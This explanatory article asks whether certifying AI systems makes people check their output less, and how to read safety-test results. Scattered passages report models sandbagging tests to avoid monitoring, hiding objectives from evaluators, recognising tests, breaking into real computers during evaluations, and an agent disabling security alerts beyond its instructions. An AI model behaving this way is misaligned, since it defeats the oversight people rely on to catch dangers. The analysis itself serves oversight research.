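Estimates for individual checkers can be very unreliable. Huang and colleagues estimated from chest X-ray data that one clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. The clinician diagnosed 38 cases and matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of them without AI and 39.5% with it. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, which is one case fewer than the clinician with AI. Huang and colleagues present the calculation only to illustrate how to apply their model.

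### What the saved time is worth

Staff could spend the time they use for checks on other work. When checking falls from 90% to 30% in the first example, they make 6,000 fewer checks per 10,000 uses. At two minutes each, that saves 200 hours, but 40 more failures go undetected. The hospital saves time overall if a missed failure takes less than five hours to put right, which may be true of a misfiled report but not of a missed cancer. In the example with two kinds of failure, the same saving is worthwhile only if a tested failure takes less than about 29 minutes to put right and an untested one less than about five hours.

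Full checking can remove the reason for using AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using under full review only where checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies figures out of a form. For work that depends on judgement, checking the answer takes almost as long as working it out.

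Another assumption in the model is that people drop checks at random. If the staff used their remaining checks on the riskiest 30% of outputs, and those contained 80% of the failures, they would miss 72 of the 200 failures that remain after approval. That is fewer than they missed before approval, when they made three times as many checks.

Breast screening suggests that reducing human checking can work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, using AI risk scores reduced the amount of scan reading without increasing the number of missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Britain's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found 10.4% more cancers with its main way of using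 AI, which could also reduce the workload by up to 31%.

But these savings came from a plan that researchers tested, whereas people who relax because of a certificate may drop useful checks along with useless ones. Risk scores also help only with failures that the software can predict. If it doesn't recognise a kind of tumour, it will give scans showing that tumour low scores, and they will get the fewest checks.

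### Approval that improves the product

Approval may also remove far more failures than the examples assume. When IIHS introduced its driver-side test, it rated only about 10% of the vehicles it tested "good" and 40% "poor". By 2023 virtually all were "good" on both the driver's side and the passenger's side, which the institute had since begun to rate. Publishing the gap seems to have led to tests for a failure that had gone untested, and carmakers fixed it.

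IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that a driver in a frontal crash was 12% less likely to die in a vehicle rated "good" than in one rated "poor". The study covered all frontal crashes because federal data don't identify small overlap crashes, the kind the test imitates. The benefit in those crashes is probably larger. But the figure measures deaths per crash, so it wouldn't show whether drivers of highly rated cars felt safer and crashed more often.

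An AI assessment could have similar benefits, and a good report might improve the remaining checks by showing users where the system is weak. But carmakers had to satisfy a demanding test with published grades. If a developer passes an easy assessment without changing anything, the system fails as often as before, and users are worse off if they give up any useful checks.

### What researchers have measured for AI

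Developers and researchers often measure AI systems' failure rates on test data, but approvals don't necessarily include those rates. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI by risk sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or gives a technical method for verifying that a system stays below the limit. Learning that a system is compliant therefore doesn't let a user put a value on *p*.

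Much less is known about how many failures people catch. According to *The Checking Problem*, all trials in regulated companies report the AI's accuracy, but almost none report how easy its errors are to detect.

Most evidence on how often people check AI output comes from self-reports. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, which could mean one output in two or one in fifty. Kelley and colleagues note that there is little research on how people check AI output in everyday use.

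How often people say they check an AI's answers can also depend on when researchers ask. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people tried a tool that displayed warnings about risks in a chatbot's answers. They reported verifying answers less often while the tool was active, which would fit risk compensation, but most later said they verified more when using chatbots without it.

The closest measurement of how approval affects checking is the small fall in self-reported vigilance in the bacteria experiment. We can't infer from it whether checking would fall from 90% to 70% or to 30%, and that difference determines whether approval helps or harms in the first example. The size of the benefit is also unknown, because no studies seem to compare the failure rates of AI systems with and without an approval requirement.

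The rate of untested failures is the hardest quantity to estimate. Assessors can't count failures they didn't look for, so the estimate has to come from problems users report once the system is in use. If users check less, they will report fewer problems, and the system will seem safer than it is.

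## What follows for published AI safety test results

Developers usually release a new AI model with a *system card*, a document that describes their safety tests and the results. Most users probably never open it and are more likely to see one sentence from it in the news or on a sales page. That sentence may be a score or a claim that testers found no dangerous capability, that the model is below a danger threshold or poses a low risk, or that it passed a standard.

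These results all sound like "it's safe", but they support different claims. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports for any safety result.

### Scores

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. The tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. This is evidence of how often that model agrees with those researchers on similar proposals. To know whether 60% is good, a reader would also need to know how often a model would agree by guessing, which would be half the time if it had to pick the better of two proposals.

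A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a November 2026 post advising developers, warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Ryan describes one of the post's examples in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needs support and help finding someone to talk to.

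Scores also depend on test conditions, such as access to web search and the number of attempts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that models' output changed with access to web search, so a score from a test without search may not hold for a product that has it. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when its model had one attempt at each task. With several attempts, the score was about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The higher score is closer to what a user can get by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result.

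A developer may also use scores to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, but small tests are bad at showing this. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and the new one to 0.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance would be less than 25%.

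### "No dangerous capability found"

A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may be unable to, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises Meta for concluding from its tests that a model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. The model did lack them, but the tests couldn't have ruled them out.

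Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use the term *fragile assurance* for safety claims that may be true but that outsiders can't check under comparable conditions, or that are stronger than the evidence supports.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if it was there. Kaur illustrates this with *red teams*, people who attack a model to make it misbehave. Suppose a red team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, and a regulator thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall from 1:1 to

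(1 − 0.9) : (1 − 0.1) = 1 : 9,

which is a probability of 10%. But if the team also gets harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. The team is just as good at breaking dangerous models in both cases, so its success rate against them isn't enough to interpret the result.

Developers could estimate a red team's success rate by having it attack a model they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

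Even that rate could mislead if the new model *sandbags*, meaning that it performs worse on purpose during a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses this possibility and also says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the system fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance of such a clean result is

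(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a system fails in 1% of uses, the chance that it gets through 300 independent tests without a failure is about 4.9%. Statisticians conventionally rule out failure rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so a developer who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 1% of uses. But at a rate of 1%, a million similar uses would still produce about 10,000 failures.

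That is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. The probability that the system is this safe also depends on what else the developer knows about it, so the 95% can't be read as that probability.

The test is much worse at detecting rarer failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail about 1,000 times in a million, but would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 questions.

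Kaur criticises people who conclude that safety tests are worthless. Suppose someone thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model then answers all 520 AdvBench prompts harmlessly, the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher one only to 44%. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones, which may cause most of the harm.

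The 300 trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. Developers tend to write them in families from the same template, so a model that handles one prompt will probably handle its relatives. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 158 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to about 1.9%, or 19,000 failures in a million uses. (This is a rough correction, as Kaur points out.)

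Sometimes even what counts as a trial is unclear. In Kaur's example, Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that were harmful. That rate was 0.24% if each of the four prompts led to one harmful response, and 1.2% if all five responses were harmful each time.

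Finally, many real uses don't count as "similar uses." Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. A clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit the failure rate on another kind. Ordinary users may well see fewer failures than the testers, since most of them aren't trying to get harmful answers. But Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare with, so the study doesn't show whether the tests resemble what an attacker would type.

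### "Threshold not crossed" and "risk low"

Developers' safety rules often name a level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a developer announces that a model hasn't crossed this threshold, the model could be far below or just under it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises policymakers not to treat thresholds as complete assurance, and to ask for other evidence, such as how the model behaves and whether outsiders can audit it.

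A statement that the risk is low is broader than a test result, because it also depends on how people will use the model and what would stop it from doing harm. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a report Anthropic had published on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it suspected that the model might have other worrying behaviours that nobody had detected, and recommended a deeper investigation of whether the model could tell when it was in a test.

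So the statement is a reason to trust an expert judgement about one kind of disaster. It isn't evidence of how carefully a lawyer should read a contract that Claude has drafted, although she might easily take "very low risk" as a reason to read it less carefully.

The evidence behind such a judgement can also be weaker than it looks. In a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought a survey the company cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

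Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, can't support some claims that a model is low-risk. Such tests work well for showing that a model has a capability or for putting an upper limit on how biased it could be. They can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. Redwood Research makes the related argument that a clean assessment should reassure people only if it would reliably catch misalignment, and that current assessments wouldn't.

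A pass may be only weak evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, that a model with one would pass the assessment 95% of the time, and that a harmless model would always pass. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is still about 9.5%.

OpenAI has some evidence that behavioural tests are better than this. Its *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. The researchers were surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. This was the company's own study, and ignoring a warning is a much more ordinary failure than concealing an objective for months. The study still suggests that test results can help buyers choose between models, even if they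 can't prove that a model is harmless.

Seth and Sankarapu would also like evaluators to examine the models' internal activity. They cite a study in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. Outside evaluators usually don't have the access this requires.

### Passing a standard

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments from around the world. They considered AI Verify the best match between claims and evidence. AI Verify is a testing framework from Singapore that turns principles into tests and questionnaires. Many of its requirements concern properties that a behavioural test can measure, so a pass is decent evidence that a system has those properties. A pass doesn't establish whether the system deceives people or has hidden objectives.

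Whether a model passes a safety test also depends on the pass threshold and on what testers count. In the simulated conversations that Anthropic recommends, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Suppose each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate. The model then passes 99% of the time if testers grade single replies, but only about 90% of the time if they grade conversations with ten replies. The real gap could be larger, because people often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, which makes later replies riskier than the first.

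The grading can also be wrong. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, and Business Standard reports that these models may rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also includes the harmful information.

### What people do when they see an accuracy figure

The experiments most similar to publishing test results are those that show people how accurate an AI system is. In an early set, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but so did the accuracy they then observed.

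Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people use such figures when some of the available systems are bad. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Some participants knew nothing about the quality of individual systems, while others saw how accurate each one was. A further group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data, which represented how well the system would handle new cases.

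People who saw only the accuracy figures avoided bad systems at high rates and made better decisions, though the benefit shrank when most systems were bad. The figures changed which systems people relied on, but people didn't delegate more often overall.

Even people with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. People with no information used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

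This counts against the idea that favourable test results generally make people careless. If good results simply encouraged people to hand over their work, those who saw them would have delegated more. Publishing results also has a clear benefit, since people can't avoid a bad system if they don't know which one it is.

The experiment couldn't show whether people check less, because each round ended once a participant delegated the decision, leaving nothing to check. Participants also saw ten systems side by side, some with good figures and some with bad ones, so the bad figures may have discouraged delegation about as much as the good ones encouraged it. A radiologist whose hospital has bought one product sees only that product's figure, which the maker will have advertised because it is high.

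### From labels to safety tests

Suppose a company's programmers hear that the AI agent they use to write code has passed its developer's safety tests. The research on labels suggests that they might then review its code less carefully, but only if several things are true.

The programmers first have to know about the result, and they might have seen a headline months ago or nothing at all.

Programmers also have to think that the result concerns their own work. Buyers of certified products often assume that a certificate covers more than it does, so programmers may well hear "passed its safety tests" and expect fewer bugs. But safety tests often cover risks like bioweapons, and the difference between a bioweapon and a bug is easier to see than the difference between the tested and untested parts of a network camera. People may therefore be less likely to overestimate what a safety result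 covers than what a certificate covers.

Even if the programmers feel safer, they may still review as much code as before. There is little evidence, even for certificates, on whether feeling safer makes people check less. Participants in the experiments so far saw certificates, seals and accuracy figures, but none read that a system had passed the kind of test described in a system card, so applying the results to safety tests is reasoning by analogy.

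Finally, skipping a review matters only if it would have caught something. A programmer can spot a bug but has little chance of spotting a hidden objective. Other failures fall in between, and people can notice them if they look. In an example from OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied this to monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI monitors how its models behave when they are used inside the company to find cases like this. It would find fewer if it monitored less whenever a model did well in tests.

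The link between test results and checking is much more direct for developers than for users. Anthropic writes that safety evaluations inform whether it releases a model and with which safeguards. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report considers that a model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities to face less monitoring, which would make sense only if the result affected the monitoring. A reassuring result can therefore reduce precautions as a matter of policy, even if nobody at the company feels any safer. This policy is sensible only if the tests would have found the danger.

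It is harder to tell whether good test results make officials less careful. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) discusses a plan for the American government to examine new models before their release, though it might not be able to block a release. Hatheway argues that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Such a review could still give buyers the impression that the government had approved the model. But the government would also be testing more than before, so the plan isn't an example of officials relaxing because of a good result.

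### Results that raised the alarm

Safety tests can also make people more careful. In September 2026 OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI has continued to develop new models and has since published system cards for GPT-6.2.

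Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems three times while outside testers were evaluating their hacking skills, because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of another Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to the company's containment, monitoring and practices for outside evaluators, as well as a planned independent review with METR. Ryan reports that Anthropic also paused many evaluations that give models internet access.

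Outside scrutiny has increased too. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had promised stronger independent assessment the month before, so the incidents may be only part of the reason.

These cases are good evidence that alarming results can lead developers to take more care. They are weaker evidence about ordinary test scores, because models that break into real computers are much more frightening than a bad score. They are also only the cases that companies announced. A team that reads a good result and cuts its monitoring by a third has no reason to publish that, so public cases will tend to show caution increasing whatever happens in private.

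### Does bad news have more effect than good news?

Some asymmetry would be reasonable, because one reproducible harmful answer proves that a model can give it, while testers can't rule out such answers by collecting harmless ones, however many they collect.

But a test that finds a failure can still lower a reader's estimate of how often the model fails. Take the person who thought a model was equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. If the rate were 1%, she would expect about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. If there is only one, her probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 13%. She should be reassured, although a headline about the one harmful answer would probably alarm most people.

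The effect of a test result also seems to depend on who hears it. A developer has a reputation to protect and can postpone a release after an alarming result. Users may respond more to a reassuring result, because checking less is easier than heeding a warning. Organisations don't always stay cautious, though. British police leaders went back to the more biased setting of their facial recognition software after a month.

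An experiment could separate people's reactions from the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.13% or half that, with equal probability. Kaur calculates that in a test with 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. The clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 41%, and the single failure raises it to about 59%. Researchers could tell one group of users about a clean result, another about a single failure and a third about neither, then give everyone the same system and count how often they check its output. If the clean result reduced checking by more than the failure increased it, the difference would have to come from how people react to good and bad news, because the evidence was equally strong.

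## Ways to grant approval that keep people checking

A regulator that wants to approve AI systems, but fears that people will become less careful, could change what the approval says, require training, make deployers organise the work differently, or give them duties that continue after the approval. The table lists the main proposals. "Tested with AI" means that researchers tried the remedy on people who were using an AI system, or believed they were, even if the researchers measured only trust.

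| Remedy | Whom it mainly reaches | Main cost | Tested with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating limits on the label | Users and deployers | Very little | Yes |
| Graded labels | Users and deployers | Setting and defending the grades | Yes |
| Expiry dates | Deployers | Repeated assessments | Apparently not |
| Telling people to be sceptical | Users | Very little | Yes |
| Practice with failures | Users | Training time and realistic examples | Only with older automation |
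| Giving one's own answer first | Users | Much of the time the AI saves | Yes |
| Planted errors | Users and deployers | Extra work and safeguards against mix-ups | Apparently not |
| Random second readings | Users and deployers | A second reader's time | Apparently not |
| Unannounced inspections | Deployers | Inspectors and disruption | Apparently not |
| Incident reporting | Deployers and officials | Staff time | Apparently not |
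| Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act | Developers and deployers | Training and compliance work | Not yet in force |

### What the label says

The easiest remedy is to state on the certificate what the assessors examined and where the system tends to fail. In a questionnaire, short explanations of what FDA approval means changed which drugs people chose, but this doesn't show that similar explanations would make people monitor an AI system more carefully.

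In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such statements on 418 people in Britain. The participants rated 15 predictions by a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up images of moles. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most. Before they started, one group got only basic information, while another saw two example predictions, one confident and one unconfident, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot even though the mole was the same.

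The second group trusted the predictions more, rating their trust at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group with basic information. They also thought the predictions were more accurate.

The two groups differed in more than the admission, so this doesn't show that admitting weaknesses raises trust. A third group saw the same two examples but nothing about rotated or blurred images. Its trust was only about two points lower than in the group that learned about the weakness, and chance could easily explain the gap. So the examples may have raised trust, and learning about the weakness may have made little difference.

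Higher trust would be fine if it matched the system's performance better. The researchers found that the statement had some effect on this match, but not consistently. Which 15 predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, whereas the briefing explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people noticed how good the predictions were. It may instead be evidence that they didn't, because the choice of predictions explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. If people's trust had closely followed the system's performance, the predictions they saw should have affected their trust a lot and the gap only a little.

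Participants in this study only gave ratings, so it did not test whether people would skip checks. A statement of limits might also help in ways that trust ratings don't measure. If a certificate lists the X-ray machines whose images the assessors used, staff at a hospital with a different machine know to test the software on their own images first, no matter how much their managers trust the product.

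Graded labels address a different mistake, reading a minimum standard as excellence. A product that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that passed easily, but a label with several levels can show the difference. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants graded low, intermediate or high for data security and privacy. Better grades raised trust and lowered anxiety. Some labels showed the grade as a traffic light and others gave it in words. People trusted products more on average when the label was in words, so spelling out a grade doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

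In Pfeuffer's later study, which used traffic lights to label overall trustworthiness, people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted products with a green light more than other people did, and products with a red light less. If this holds up, graded labels would be least useful to the people who know least about AI. Pfeuffer advises caution, partly because ratings near the bottom of the scale had little room to fall.

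Her participants read about the seven criteria behind the grade but weren't told how well a product had to do to get a green light. The grade still changed their trust, so a lenient grade would presumably have misled them.

A graded label can make people warier of a weak product, whereas under a plain certificate scheme a weak product just has no certificate. But a green light is still an approval, and people might check a product with the top grade even less than one with an ordinary certificate. Pfeuffer didn't measure checking in either study.

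An expiry date on a certificate would remind hospitals that test results go out of date. A certificate that expired whenever the AI model changed would match the risk more closely than one that lasted a year. However, the German mammography product would then have needed three new assessments in under two years, and a developer might delay a useful fix to avoid the expense. No experiment seems to have tested whether either kind of expiry makes people check more.

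### Warnings and practice

Telling people to be careful is almost as easy as changing the label. In Peters and Scharlau's study, all participants sorted images into two categories, first without help and then with supposed AI advice. The sceptical group read that people's intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then recovered.

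Advice improved both groups' performance by almost the same amount. On a standard measure of how well people can tell two categories apart, the sceptical group gained 0.85 and the other group 0.89. The paper's abstract describes this as a worsening, but the uncertainty around the two figures overlaps, so the instruction probably made almost no difference overall. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the benefit that the researchers had expected. (The abstract also says that trust rose after the advice got worse, while the discussion says it fell, so the trust ratings are hard to use.)

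The sceptical group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 86%. Its members were only a little more cautious, but they benefited slightly less from correct advice.

Participants read the instruction only at the start, which may be why it did so little. Peters and Scharlau mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed in view while people used a chatbot reduced over-reliance. A sentence on a certificate in the purchasing department's files is more like an instruction that people read once.

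Letting people experience failures seems to work better than telling them about failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a companion to the process-plant experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when a fault occurred and suggested a diagnosis. The trainers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

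In the test that followed, the students who had seen the failures looked up about a third more readings while the aid reported no problem than those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures. Each group had only about ten people, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

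When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The other students had apparently picked up from the first miss what they would have learned in training. In a hospital, that first miss might be a patient's tumour, so it's much better for radiologists to learn this on practice scans.

However, the training helped only with the kind of failure the students had seen. Those who had seen missed alarms did not verify the aid's diagnoses any more than the others did, and about three quarters of all the students followed a false diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite pattern in their earlier work, where false diagnoses in training made people verify diagnoses but not watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm. A hospital would therefore have to give its radiologists practice with every kind of failure it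 wants them to catch. It could easily collect scans with missed tumours for this practice, but not examples of failures that nobody has thought of.

One in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't fully prevent automation bias. It's also a reason to measure whether people catch errors as well as whether they check.

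### Planted errors

Real bombs are too rare to keep airport screeners alert, so many airports use *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener who doesn't report the threat within a set time gets a message that she missed it. She also gets a message if she catches it or reports a threat when the machine hasn't added one.

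A hospital could do something similar by adding scans with known tumours to those its software has marked as normal. If a radiologist signed off one of the added scans as normal, she would get a message about the tumour.

Planting scans with known tumours should help because people tend to overlook rare things. Suppose software marks 1,000 scans "normal" and 10 of them contain tumours. Adding 100 planted scans would raise the share with a tumour from 1% to 10%. If radiologists missed tumours as often as people missed the tools in the luggage-like pictures, they would miss about 1.6 of the 10 real tumours instead of 3, but they would have to read 10% more scans. This is probably optimistic, since good software makes far fewer mistakes than one in a hundred, and the hospital would need to plant proportionally more scans for each real tumour the software missed. People in the 1993 simulator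 also monitored the computer better when its reliability varied, and planted errors could provide some of that variation without making the software worse.

Planted errors can also keep people checking when a certificate has convinced them that it isn't worth the time. In the earlier example, the user with a certified system believed that only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, so she expected a two-minute check to save just 0.75 minutes and skipped it. Now suppose that her employer plants errors in another 1% of outputs, and that she would give up 300 minutes to avoid the consequences of missing one. Since a check catches half of all errors, the planted errors add

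0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.5 minutes

to the value of a check. The total is now 2.25 minutes, so she checks. If the real error rate is 2%, she will find this out, which she might never have done otherwise.

But if the certificate was right that the rate is 0.5%, planted errors make her spend two minutes on checks that save less than one minute. Planted errors keep people checking whether or not the checks are worthwhile, so they make the most sense where failures are serious.

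Managers may value planted errors mainly because they measure how well people check. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that many airports use projected threats to measure their screeners' performance. If a hospital's radiologists catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between about 71% and 87%. Trials of AI almost never provide such an estimate.

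The figure is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener might learn to recognise the flaws in the images and catch nearly every projected bomb without getting any better at finding real ones. A hospital would have the same problem if it planted old scans from a different machine. It would also have to make sure that no planted scan ended up in a real patient's record or delayed a real diagnosis.

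### Second opinions

A hospital could also have colleagues reread a random sample of the scans that a radiologist has signed off. If the hospital signs off 50,000 "normal" scans a year, rereading 2% of them, or 1,000 scans, would take just over eight hours at 30 seconds each. A 2% chance of a second reading is too small for the first reader to rely on, but if they knew that every scan would be reread, they might leave the work to the second reader, which is the shirking that Sagan warned about.

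A sample of 1,000 second readings provides little information about rare mistakes. If one in 1,000 signed-off scans shows a missed tumour, the sample will contain one such scan on average, and 37% of samples that size will contain none. Planted errors are a far better measure of how well people detect a known kind of failure. But second readings can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so a hospital has reason to use both.

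Another option is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance. The result also fits the finding that doctors and laypeople defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. But people then have to work through every case, so a hospital that bought software to save radiologists from reading normal scans would lose most of the benefit. It might still be worth doing for a sample of scans, or for those where a mistake would be most serious.

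### Duties after approval

Death rates in American hospitals were slightly lower during weeks with unannounced inspections, which suggests that inspections can change what staff do. Inspectors of AI systems could have a longer-lasting effect if they examined records as well as observing staff. A log of which scans radiologists opened in the past year would show whether they had kept checking when no inspector was there. It wouldn't show whether they had looked properly, so inspectors might also ask for the results of tests with planted errors.

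Incident reports help find failures that an assessment missed, but officials can't interpret the number of reports without knowing how well people check. Suppose a hospital reports 12 failures in a year. If its staff catch 80% of failures, the software failed about 15 times. If they catch 30%, it failed about 40 times. An official who sees only the reports might think that a hospital with careless staff has better software than one with careful staff.

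Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must enable awareness of this bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article about courts that use AI.

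These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so it applies to a hospital's X-ray software.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty of awareness will achieve much as it stands. It falls mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on where and how people use a system. Providers can explain the problem in their manuals, but they don't control working conditions such as a radiologist's backlog. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias instead of just requiring awareness.

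The experiments give some support to the view that knowing an aid can fail may not be enough to keep people checking it. The students who overlooked the missed alarm knew that their aid could fail, and so did the people in the 1993 simulator. Radiologists may likewise truthfully tell an official that they know about automation bias and still check very little.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to comply with the Act, draw on the research and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Such a standard could, for example, require practice with failures or a minimum detection rate for planted errors. An inspector could verify either requirement much more easily than they could verify awareness.

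### Too many warnings

The studies of warnings found little evidence that making people more careful also makes them reject useful systems. The sceptical instruction reduced acceptance of correct advice by less than one percentage point, and learning about the melanoma system's weakness didn't lower trust in it. Red lights did make people less willing to use Pfeuffer's imaginary products, but a low grade is meant to do this when a product deserves it.

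A bigger worry is that people stop paying attention to warnings. Huegli (2021) describes this *cry-wolf effect* in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport screeners who work with automatic explosives detectors. Operators who get many false alarms begin to ignore alarms altogether. A general disclaimer isn't quite an alarm, because it doesn't point to a problem with a particular output. But if it appears on every output and nearly all of them are fine, people have just as much reason to stop reading it.

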